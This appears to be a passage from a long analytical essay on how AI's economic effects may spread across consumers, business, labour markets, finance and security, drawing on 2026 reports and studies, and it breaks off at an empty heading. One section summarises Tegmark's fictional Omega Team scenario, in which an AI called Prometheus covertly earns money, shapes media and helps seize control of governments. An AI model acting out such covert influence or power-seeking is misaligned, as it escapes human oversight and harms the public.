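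NPR (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, asked seven chatbots about voting logistics, and in October 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's answers. Nobody knows how many people acted on a wrong answer, but missing a registration deadline could prevent someone from voting, which is a larger effect than a shift of a few points in opinion.

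### AI companions and loneliness

Short experiments on AI companions are fairly encouraging. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. In a week-long test, people also felt less lonely after each session.

A longer experiment by Fang and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, was less encouraging. They assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, with different combinations of text or voice and types of conversation. Voice seemed to help at first, but its advantage faded among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

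The experiment controlled the kind of chatbot people used, but not how long they used it. Lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more, so the link with heavy use doesn't show that chatbots cause loneliness. The two studies are compatible, because talking to a chatbot can comfort someone in the short term and still replace a friendship over a year. Testing that would take a much longer experiment with a comparison group that has no chatbot.

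### Advertising, shops and creative work

Personal use of chatbots suits advertisers because people who ask about holidays or shoes reveal what they may soon buy. AI is also making existing advertising more effective. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports that Meta credits its AI models with an 8.3% increase in clicks on Facebook adverts and a 15.7% increase in conversions, such as purchases. These are Meta's own figures, and some of the extra purchases would probably otherwise have gone to other sellers.

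Agents could undermine advertising in shops because they can compare a thousand products without using banners. Amazon earns tens of billions of dollars a year from adverts, which gives it another reason to block agents. But an agent's owner could charge for access instead. Meta plans to offer Muse free to most people and charge businesses fees on the transactions it arranges. Suppose one shop sells a kettle for $50 and pays a 5% fee, while another sells it for $49 and pays nothing. The agent's owner would earn $2.50 by recommending the first shop, but the user would pay $1 more. Nothing suggests that Muse does this, but regulators could ask Meta to prove that fees don't affect its recommendations.

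The network could also become hard to leave. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says in CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* that Meta isn't charging everyone up front partly because it wants to build a network of people and businesses. If shops have to work with one or two agents to reach their customers, the owners of those agents could raise fees, much as app stores have.

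Governments may worry about who runs these assistants. Someone who uses one for health questions, news and shopping gives its owner, and possibly the owner's government, some influence over all three, which is close to the bad version of Forethought's epistemics-first path. Muse isn't available outside North America, and Europeans waited two months for Dots, so access already depends on decisions made in California. Open models, which Breeden says may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months, give other countries a partial alternative. But these models still need computing power, and a government that builds a national assistant could bias its answers too.

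The effect on creative jobs depends on who chooses the work. Listeners mostly choose human musicians, so recorded music looks safer than you might expect from the number of AI-generated songs being uploaded. A company that needs an illustration for a leaflet may care mainly about cost. Meta says nine million small businesses already use at least one of its AI tools for making adverts, though many of them might never have hired a designer anyway.

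Creative work also has value for the people who do it. *Creative destruction* (2026) measures this value in an experiment where people design computer games with an AI coding agent. The designers state how much they would pay to do the job instead of skipping it. If AI took over the work, they would lose this value, and estimates based only on consumers would leave out that loss.

### Tegmark's Omega Team

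The physicist Max Tegmark imagined a media-led path to transformative AI in the opening of *Life 3.0* (2017). A secret group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, builds an AI called Prometheus that is very good at improving AI. The team first uses Prometheus to earn money from small online jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, then to make animated films and series that the public believes are the work of human studios. The profits pay for new technology companies and later for news channels that win people's trust. The team then uses its money and influence to take control of the world's governments.

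Tegmark was right that AI would do much of the work of building AI, as Anthropic's code figures suggest, and that it would produce convincing media cheaply. The first step in the story has also held up well, because paid computer work has become AI's best source of income.

But the money came mostly from selling AI openly to businesses, not from secretly selling AI-made products to consumers. Tegmark's Omega Team needed no outside investors, whereas Anthropic has sold shares to the public. The team also had no serious rivals, while several companies now sell similar models. And producing media was never the only difficulty, since an unknown studio has to compete for viewers with everything else they could watch.

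In Tegmark's defence, Prometheus made films that people loved, and today's AI music hasn't had to meet that standard. If a future system made songs that listeners preferred to human ones, the first public sign might be a rise in streams by real listeners on a service like Deezer, probably before anyone knew who had made the songs.

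## Work through the case where business comes first

Businesses already spend more on AI than consumers do, and coding agents account for much of the recent growth. For business to come first in outcomes as well as spending, AI would have to change how much firms produce and whom they employ, including in offices where nobody writes code.

### Why software went first

A programmer can quickly find out whether an AI agent's work is any good. The agent changes the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again before a person looks at the result. The tests catch many mistakes with little effort, though passing them doesn't prove that the program does what the customer wanted. If a bad change gets through, the team can usually go back to the previous version.

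The work is also already digital. A code repository holds the program, its history and often the reasons for earlier decisions, so an agent starts with most of what it needs. In other kinds of work, that information may be spread across emails, phone calls and one manager's memory. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, suggest that missing context like this limits the more complex business uses of AI.

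Paying by use makes it easy to start. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens (small pieces of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. A job that involves reading 2 million tokens and writing 200,000 costs $24. A manager can try one job without hiring anyone or signing a long contract, then buy more if it works.

Most office work lacks at least one of these advantages. An agent can compare a contract with a checklist, but nobody can test beforehand whether the contract will hold up in court. Before relying on the agent, a law firm would have to write down what a good result looks like, give the agent access to the right files, and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

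The firm may also have to reorganise. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 of the company's business customers, found that the most valuable uses often involved changing people's roles. When engineers produce code faster, for example, the people who review it and sell the product have to keep up. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* describes a company that tried to double its expert reviewers' output with an automated approval process. The reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards. Their reluctance is understandable, since firms often need experts to help build the system that might replace them.

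### Can AI complete a whole project?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including architecture, game development, video and data analysis. A professional had already completed each project, in a median time of 11.5 hours and for a median price of $200. The agent received the same brief and files as the professional. Three people compared the two results, and a majority decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

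In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects made up 1.2% of the total value, so it mostly succeeded on cheaper ones. Agents often handed in corrupt or unfinished files, such as an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, and the previous Fable model 17.9%. The main test uses 230 of the projects, so the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, and Fable 5.2's lead is much too large to be luck.

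An agent that fails most of the time can still save money, because the client can try it first and hire a person if it fails. A 41.3% chance of avoiding a $200 bill is worth about $83, and a run costs $24, which leaves about $59 to pay for checking the work. The index's evaluators took about 11 minutes per project, but they could compare the agent's work with the professional's version, which a client wouldn't have.

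The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team, so even a score of 100% wouldn't mean AI could do every remote job. It also leaves out back-end programming, which is hard to judge on the evaluators' web platform but is probably among the things AI does best.

### How businesses use Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, shows that use is still uneven across occupations. In the June edition (Anthropic, 2026), computer and mathematical jobs account for roughly 30% of Claude use but only 4% of American employment. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so AI use as a whole is probably less concentrated.

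Businesses that build Claude into their own software through an API delegate more to it than people who chat with it. Appel and colleagues found that in August 2025, 77% of API use was automation, in which Claude does the task with little discussion, compared with about half of use in the chat app. The most common API tasks also tended to be more expensive, which suggests that businesses cared more about the model's abilities than its price.

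Claude was less reliable on longer tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that in November 2025, Claude succeeded on about 60% of API tasks that would take a person less than an hour, but on only 45% of those that would take more than five hours. Its success rate fell much more slowly as tasks got longer in the chat app, where people could correct it along the way. Those Claude models are now a year old, so the rates themselves are out of date.

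Use is gradually spreading to more tasks. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks in the chat app fell from 24% of use in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026. On the API, the top ten still made up 33%. This difference would make sense if individuals can try a new task in a minute, while a firm has to build and test a system for each one.

### Better productivity, same profits

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report for the consulting firm McKinsey. Eighty percent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

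Part of the gap comes from differences between the questions. Only people who used AI in their own jobs answered the first one, and even a small improvement counted. People can also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, though the tools they used are long out of date. The second question is about a whole organisation, and some respondents may not know what has affected its profits.

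But both answers could also be accurate. Suppose a firm has $15 million in revenue and $10 million in staff costs. If 80% of its staff save 4% of their time, that time is worth $320,000. If they turn half of it into work the firm can sell, the firm gains $160,000, or $60,000 after paying $100,000 for AI tools. If its rivals do the same and competition forces everyone to cut prices by 0.5%, the firm loses $75,000 in revenue. It ends up $15,000 worse off even though its staff are more productive, because customers get the benefit through lower prices.

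Staff don't always spend the time they save on more work. One manager complained to Anthropic's interviewers that employees were using ten spare hours a week to walk their dogs, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026).

Only 6% of McKinsey's respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and also called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. That fits David's account of factories that gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their machines. But well-run firms may be better at making money and at reorganising, so the survey can't show that redesign caused the profits.

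### From tasks to economic growth

A simple formula links savings on individual tasks to the productivity of the whole economy:

> productivity gain ≈ affected tasks' share of output × average cost saving

If AI cuts costs by 20% on tasks that make up 10% of output, for example, productivity rises by about 2%.

The economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to forecast growth in total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. He took an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Early experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs on such tasks by about 27%. Labour is a little over half of all costs, so the average saving was 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of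 about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

Those inputs date from before agents could finish whole projects. The table changes them one at a time, and each row keeps the changes above it. It uses Fable 5.2's 41.3% success rate as a rough stand-in for the share of exposed work worth automating. The original 23% was also a stand-in, since it came from a study of computer vision. The last two changes are assumptions.

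| Inputs | Share of output affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Firms automate 41.3% of exposed work | 8.2% | 14.4% | 1.2% |
| AI halves labour costs on that work | 8.2% | 26.7% | 2.2% |
| AI can affect half of all work | 20.7% | 26.7% | 5.5% |

Even the last row adds only about half a percentage point a year, which would be very welcome but not transformative.

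Anthropic's estimate is of a similar size. The company first calculated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity, or output per hour. The Decoder reports that this fell to between 1.0 and 1.2 points once Anthropic allowed for tasks on which Claude fails, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 once it allowed for essential tasks that AI can't speed up. Labour productivity usually grows faster than total factor productivity, because firms also invest in more equipment. If labour receives 60% of income, Anthropic's lowest range converts to a gain of about 4% to 5% in total factor productivity over ten years, more than five times Acemoglu's figure.

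Tasks that stay manual hold back the total because they take up a growing share of the time that remains. If AI makes a share s of a job m times faster and the rest no faster, output per hour is multiplied by

> 1/(1 − s + s/m)

A team that spends 40% of its time writing code produces 47% more if it becomes five times faster at coding. If writing code took no time, the team would produce only 67% more.

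Anthropic's staff have run into this limit. Engineers there submit about five times as many code changes as they did six months earlier, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. But Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees outside technical teams would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

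The first formula works best for small changes, and it leaves out new products and faster research. If AI cut costs by 70% on 70% of all work, average costs would fall by almost half, and the same resources could produce nearly twice as much. That is much closer to Karnofsky's test for transformative AI, whose threshold is more than half of the world's wages. The main disagreement is therefore about how much work AI will be able to take over. Acemoglu's inputs now look too low, though his arithmetic is fine.

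### Data centres and GDP

AI has so far affected the American economy more through construction than through productivity. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the effect of the boom in data centres, and found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went to imports, which don't add to American output. Including the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, the total effect was about 0.6%.

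Other economists have also lowered their estimates because of imports. Goldman Sachs put the effect of AI investment on American growth in 2025 at "basically zero", according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*.

None of this is evidence that businesses get more done with AI, because a data centre adds to GDP during construction even if nobody uses it later. Furman sees some signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour rose by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, while total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms were using their workers and equipment, rose by 0.07%. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the recent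 improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

### Jobs for young workers

The best evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP on millions of American workers up to June 2026. It finds no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

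The 19% is the gap between employment in more and less exposed jobs, not the share of these young workers who lost their jobs. If employment in less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, a 19% gap would mean employment in exposed jobs had fallen by about 11%. The gap is also too small to stand out in national figures. If people aged 22 to 25 are 8% of all workers and 30% of them are in highly exposed jobs, a 19% gap comes to less than 0.5% of total employment, and some of those people will have found other work.

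Firms seem to be reducing their junior staff more through slower hiring than through layoffs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted AI employed fewer junior workers relative to senior ones, mainly because they hired fewer. Anthropic's interviews with 58 companies fit this pattern. Only two said AI had eliminated a role and put someone out of work, but about two-thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without it, Under30CEO reports. Ten had hired more people because of AI, mostly to install and support it. All 58 were Claude customers, so they can't represent businesses in general.

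Anthropic's own hiring shows why a falling share of junior hires can be misleading. Juniors fell from 27% of its technical hires to 9%, according to NDTV, while the company tripled in size within a year. If technical hiring also tripled, Anthropic hired as many juniors as before.

The main objection to blaming AI is that, as the title of a 2026 paper puts it, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back, so young programmers would have had a difficult few years even without AI. Survey data also conflict with the payroll data. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* notes that a 2025 study by Chandar, one of the three researchers behind the payroll study, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed jobs in the government's household survey. Still,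 the payroll gap was 16% in the 2025 version of the payroll study and has continued to widen, which is hard to explain by a shock in 2022 alone. AI is probably responsible for part of the gap, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

Danish research found almost no effect on pay or hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers with official records of pay and hours. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average. The first version of the study ruled out average effects of more than 1% on either measure, and a later version, covering two years after ChatGPT's release, ruled out effects of more than 2%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a national American study with a similar result.

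The Danish and American payroll findings can both be right. An average across all ages can hide a fall among the youngest, and people who already have jobs may notice nothing when their employer stops advertising new jobs. The Danish data also end before coding agents became good enough to set off the recent burst of spending.

Students are already reacting. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years it fell by 18%, and graduate enrolment fell by 27%, although a drop in foreign students may explain some of that. These figures reflect students' expectations, which can be wrong. American computer science enrolment also fell after the dot-com crash, and employers were short of programmers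 a decade later.

### Call centres and offshore offices

Call centres may be the clearest case of a whole occupation starting to shrink. Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

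But in the Philippines, one of the largest centres of this work, the outsourcing industry association says its member firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026). That figure includes other outsourced office work, and companies may have moved jobs there from more expensive countries, so it doesn't contradict Revelio's global total.

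Low wages also protect these jobs for a while. Suppose an AI system costs $5 an hour to run and supervise. Replacing a worker who costs $20 an hour saves $15, but replacing one who costs $4 saves nothing. If the AI's cost fell to $2, both jobs would be at risk. A country that sells office services could therefore keep growing for several years and then lose work quickly.

There are early signs that companies are replacing outsourced workers with AI. Qubit reports that nine of the 58 companies Anthropic interviewed had cut contractors, and that one financial firm had dropped well over 100 foreign data processors and developers. Outsourced tasks are easier to give to an AI agent because the firm has usually already described them precisely enough for a stranger to do. Qubit warns that such cuts could affect Hungary, where many international companies run service centres. The risk is greater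 for India, whose technology industry employs more than 5 million people. These countries would lose export income, while much of the money saved would go to firms in richer countries.

### Software companies' shares

Investors have worried that businesses will build software with AI instead of buying it. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software and data, lost about 16% of its market value in a day in early February 2026, after Anthropic released add-ons that let Claude do legal and other office work.

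Shares can fall this far before a company loses any customers, because most of their value depends on profits many years away. A common formula for a company's value divides next year's payout to shareholders by the return they require minus the payout's expected growth rate. If shareholders require 9% and expect growth of 5%, the company is worth 25 times the payout. If they lower their growth forecast to 3%, it is worth about 17 times the payout, a fall of a third.

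The threat to software vendors is real but still limited. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. But of 100 internal tools that Anthropic's interviewees described in detail, 80 automated work that people had done by hand, and only 20 replaced a vendor's software. A company that writes its own payroll system also has to update it whenever tax law changes. Vendors of simple tools are probably in more danger than those whose customers pay for data, security and support.

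### Taxes, inequality and professional work

Governments could lose revenue even if output rises, because most of them tax wages more heavily than profits. A single American worker who earns $80,000 brings in about $21,000 a year in federal income and payroll taxes, including the employer's part. If a firm replaces the worker with AI that costs $20,000 a year, its profit rises by about $66,000. At the 21% corporate rate, it pays about $14,000 more in tax, so the government loses about a third of the revenue it collected on the worker's wages. The AI company and the shareholders would pay some tax too, and the worker may find another job, but the government could lose more if the AI company is abroad.

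The effect on inequality is less certain. Moving income from wages to profits would favour shareholders, and The Decoder reports that people who have used Claude for longer get better results, which could widen gaps between workers. But AI can also help beginners catch up, if employers hire them. An earlier study of customer support by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that AI suggestions raised productivity by 14% on average and by 34% among the least experienced staff.

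Professional jobs may change even where they survive. In one of two Anthropic examples reported by The Decoder, travel agents could lose the planning and be left with ticketing and payments, which would require less skill. In the other, property managers could lose the bookkeeping and be left with negotiation, which would require more. At Anthropic, hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical expertise.

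Some of this would take away the independence that professionals' status gives them. Qubit describes a department head who uses AI every morning to check how much each employee did per hour. In TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs*, an executive at another company calls the result a "panopticon effect", after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching.

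Professions also depend on training juniors. A law firm that gives its routine work to AI saves money now but will have fewer experienced lawyers in ten years. Each firm may hope to hire people its rivals have trained, but if they all do this, the profession will run short. Licensing rules could slow this shift to AI, since a client can sue a lawyer but not a model. However, the rules would do little for juniors if one lawyer can sign off on the work of many agents.

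### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published the bleakest well-known version of this case in February 2026. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* is written as a memo from June 2028, and Citrini presents it as a scenario, not a prediction. In it, AI agents replace office workers, who then spend less. Firms that lose sales try to save money by replacing more workers with AI. American unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index falls 38% from its peak. Official figures still show healthy output, but Citrini calls it "ghost GDP" because the machines producing it don't buy anything.

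A small version of this is possible. Suppose 2% of GDP moves from wages to profits. If workers would have spent 80 cents of each dollar and shareholders spend only 30 cents, spending falls by 1% of GDP. Other firms then lose sales and cut jobs too, which might bring the total drop to 1.5%.

Economists replied that the scenario leaves out most of what would offset weak demand. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, argued that AI lowers costs, so prices should fall and people's incomes should buy more. It also pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. The economics writer Noah Smith complained that Citrini had no clear model of the whole economy. In most such models, the central bank would respond to weak demand by cutting interest rates, and the government could send people money.

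These replies are mostly convincing, but they depend on timing. Prices may take years to fall, and a person who loses a job this month still has to pay the mortgage. Cheaper loans also do less for employment if firms use them to buy AI, especially when most of the equipment comes from abroad, as Furman found.

The weakest part of the scenario is its speed. A rise in unemployment from roughly 4% to 10.2% would put about 10 million more Americans out of work, or more than 500,000 a month between now and June 2028. Payroll data show no widespread job losses so far, and firms tend to overestimate how quickly they will cut staff. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had. Another 39% expect cuts in the coming year.

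AI alone has perhaps a 1% or 2% chance of pushing American unemployment above 10% by mid-2028. A rise of one or two percentage points because firms stop hiring is much more plausible. An early sign would be experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI starting to fall behind, as the youngest workers already have, while company profits keep rising.

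## Test whether the sectors can be put in order at all

All four sectors rely on the same few models and can benefit as soon as those improve. The four cases are each based on one sector leading while the others wait, but that lead may last only until the others adopt the same model.

A sector will put a good enough model to routine use at T + L, where T is the date the model appears and L is the sector's lag. One sector's lead over another is the difference between their lags, so it doesn't depend on T. If enterprise needs two years and finance needs three, enterprise leads by a year whether the model arrives in 2027 or 2035. But an advance in one sector can shorten the lag in another, sometimes drastically.

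### From coding to trading in six days

In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded anything describes using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to build an automated trading system in six days. It trades on prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. A language model estimates the event's probability from news and social media, and the system buys when the price looks too low. The hydrologist thinks a start-up would have needed a team of eight to build it five years ago.

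The system sizes its bets with the Kelly criterion, a formula that maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's money. If a contract costs c dollars and pays $1 with probability p, the best share of the money to bet is

> (p − c)/(1 − c)

If the language model puts the probability at 50% and the contract costs 40 cents, the system bets a sixth of its money. If the market's 40% is correct, the system has risked that money for no expected profit. Coding skill clearly reached finance very quickly here, but the article gives no trading results, so it isn't clear that trading skill did. Prediction markets are also small and easy to join, so the case is weaker evidence about share or bond trading.

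The hydrologist is more worried about thousands of people building similar systems on the same models. Suppose N systems each misjudge a price by a typical amount s, and any two of their errors have correlation r. Their average error then has a typical size of

> s√(r + (1 − r)/N)

With 1,000 independent systems, the average error is only about 3% of s, the typical error of one system, because most of the mistakes cancel out. If the correlation between the systems' errors, r, is 0.5, the average error is about 71% of s, and adding more systems barely reduces it. Regulators might also miss the problem, since they mostly monitor firms that report to them, not hobbyists.

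### Software flaws that affect every sector

A model that is good at fixing software is usually good at finding ways to break it, because both require working out what a program does with unexpected input. In 2026, the security flaws that such models found alarmed bank regulators, because banks use much of the same software as everyone else.

In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They expected the targets to include hospitals and water treatment plants. Some of the companies sell security products, so they have a reason to sound urgent, but the warning shows why sectors are hard to rank. AI can change outcomes in a sector before the sector adopts it. For example, an AI-enabled attack could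 badly harm a water company that has never used AI.

### The cryptography announcement

The same skills extend to cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use at the time.

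The next discovery did concern cryptography in current use. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

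Gongora explains in *Digital security* that much of this kind of protection depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two huge prime numbers but can't feasibly recover them from the product. Anyone who found a shortcut could read private messages and might be able to impersonate a bank.

The companies haven't named the algorithms. Matthew Prince, who runs the security company Cloudflare and says he was briefed on the findings, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common cryptographic methods, was affected. But the Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery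 is new and valid and concerns algorithms in use.

Banks, armies, hospitals and shoppers may all depend on the affected methods, so a single discovery could reach every sector at once. But the US government knew first and told Britain through classified channels, and the public got a general warning on December 2. An intelligence agency could use early knowledge for attack as well as defence, though it isn't public whether the companies gave the government their methods.

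The sectors won't all be safe at the same time either. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Britain aims to move its most important services by 2031 and the rest by 2035, although 70% of the country's internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Gongora, whose colleague is developing encryption technology, says organisations accept that they must upgrade and then ask whether it can wait a few more years.

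A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows who loses most by waiting. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years until the owner has upgraded, and z the years until an attacker can break the old protection. The data is at risk if

> x + y > z

because an attacker can record it now and read it later. Suppose the upgrade takes five years and a practical attack is ten years away. A card number that expires in three years is safe, but a diplomatic cable that must stay secret for 25 years is not. So the same weakness is more urgent for governments than for shops, even if both use the same software.

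### Competition for computing power

Sectors can also slow each other down because they buy the same scarce chips. Prices for renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Suppose the hourly price rises from $2.50 to $3.25. A trading firm that earns $10 per chip-hour keeps buying. A free chatbot that earns $3 in advertising per chip-hour starts to lose money, so its owner may reduce what free users can do.

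Trading firms may be able to pay the most per hour, but AI laboratories spend far more in total. Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre and part of another from its rival xAI for up to $15 billion a year, nearly six times the yearly average of Jane Street's deal with Crusoe. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and kept growing by a third each year, it would reach about 40% after two and a half years and roughly 80% after five.

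The laboratories wouldn't keep all of the computing capacity for themselves, since much of it runs models for customers. But they would have more say over which customers to serve when there isn't enough for everyone, and over how much to reserve for their own research.

Governments can sometimes overrule the market. The Pentagon has long used the 1950 Defense Production Act to put its orders ahead of private ones, and in a war it might try to do the same with data centres. Long contracts are also an obstacle for late buyers, even those with plenty of money. Some large cloud companies have secured memory chips until 2030 or 2031, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage*.

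Consumers are already paying for the memory shortage. Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) reports that AI orders and long contracts take up about half of the available manufacturing capacity, according to the market research firm IDC. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026, to $586, and by another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. It expects phone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, and sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million to about 180 million.

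Part of the rise in the average price comes from cheap phones disappearing, which still hurts people who wanted one. If phones under $200 cost $150 on average and the average price of all other phones stayed the same, the change in what people buy would explain roughly half of the increase between 2025 and 2027.

The shortage could also delay consumer use of AI. Many people in Africa and Asia, where ChatGPT has grown fastest, depend on cheap phones. IDC doesn't expect relief before the second half of 2028, and even then memory makers will probably serve AI customers first because those sales earn them more. Heavy demand from businesses and laboratories could therefore put consumers further behind, even though they can use the same models.

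### AI research inside the laboratories

AI research is the fifth candidate for going first. The overlap rule counts it as enterprise, but a forecaster should list it separately because an AI system that speeds up AI research leads to a better model for every sector, whereas a better payroll system mostly helps one firm. The silent intelligence explosion would begin with AI speeding up AI research.

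The best-known case against expecting this is Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which starts with how much research and development (R&D) has contributed to the economy. American labour productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. R&D accounts for only about 0.4 percentage points of that, or 20%, while investment in equipment and buildings accounts for about half. American firms spend about $5 trillion a year on such investment and $1 trillion on R&D.

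Automating ordinary labour could raise output much more than automating R&D. Epoch AI estimates the labour elasticity of output at about 0.6, meaning that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, and thinks this is around five times the elasticity for R&D. With those elasticities, doubling the economy's effective labour would raise output by about 52%, while doubling R&D would raise it by about 9%.

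Epoch AI also argues that research is harder to automate than it looks. It judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. An AI system that could do the rest could probably do many other jobs too, so broad automation should come before the automation of research.

Its third argument is that AI research needs computing power as well as ideas. Suppose the speed of progress P depends equally on research effort E and computing power for experiments C, both of which start at 1:

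> P = (½E^(−3/7) + ½C^(−3/7))^(−7/3)

In this formula, research effort can replace computing power about as easily as labour and machines can replace each other in American factories, a comparison Epoch AI also uses. Ten times as much research effort makes progress only 2.4 times faster. Even unlimited effort can't make it more than about five times faster, because running experiments still takes computing power. Epoch AI accepts that nobody has a good estimate of how replaceable computing power is.

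Critics reply that medical research is a poor guide to AI research, which happens on computers and has few legal restrictions. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing them is worth a lot. An unreliable system can still be useful, because researchers can try many ideas and keep the best. AI companies know this work better than any other, so it is an obvious place for them to start.

Another criticism is that economic value is the wrong measure. A cure for cancer might matter much more to people than its effect on output would suggest, and a government may care more about leading in weapons or chips than about total growth. These criticisms weaken Epoch AI's argument about which work AI will automate first, but they don't refute its figures on past growth.

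### What TasteVal found

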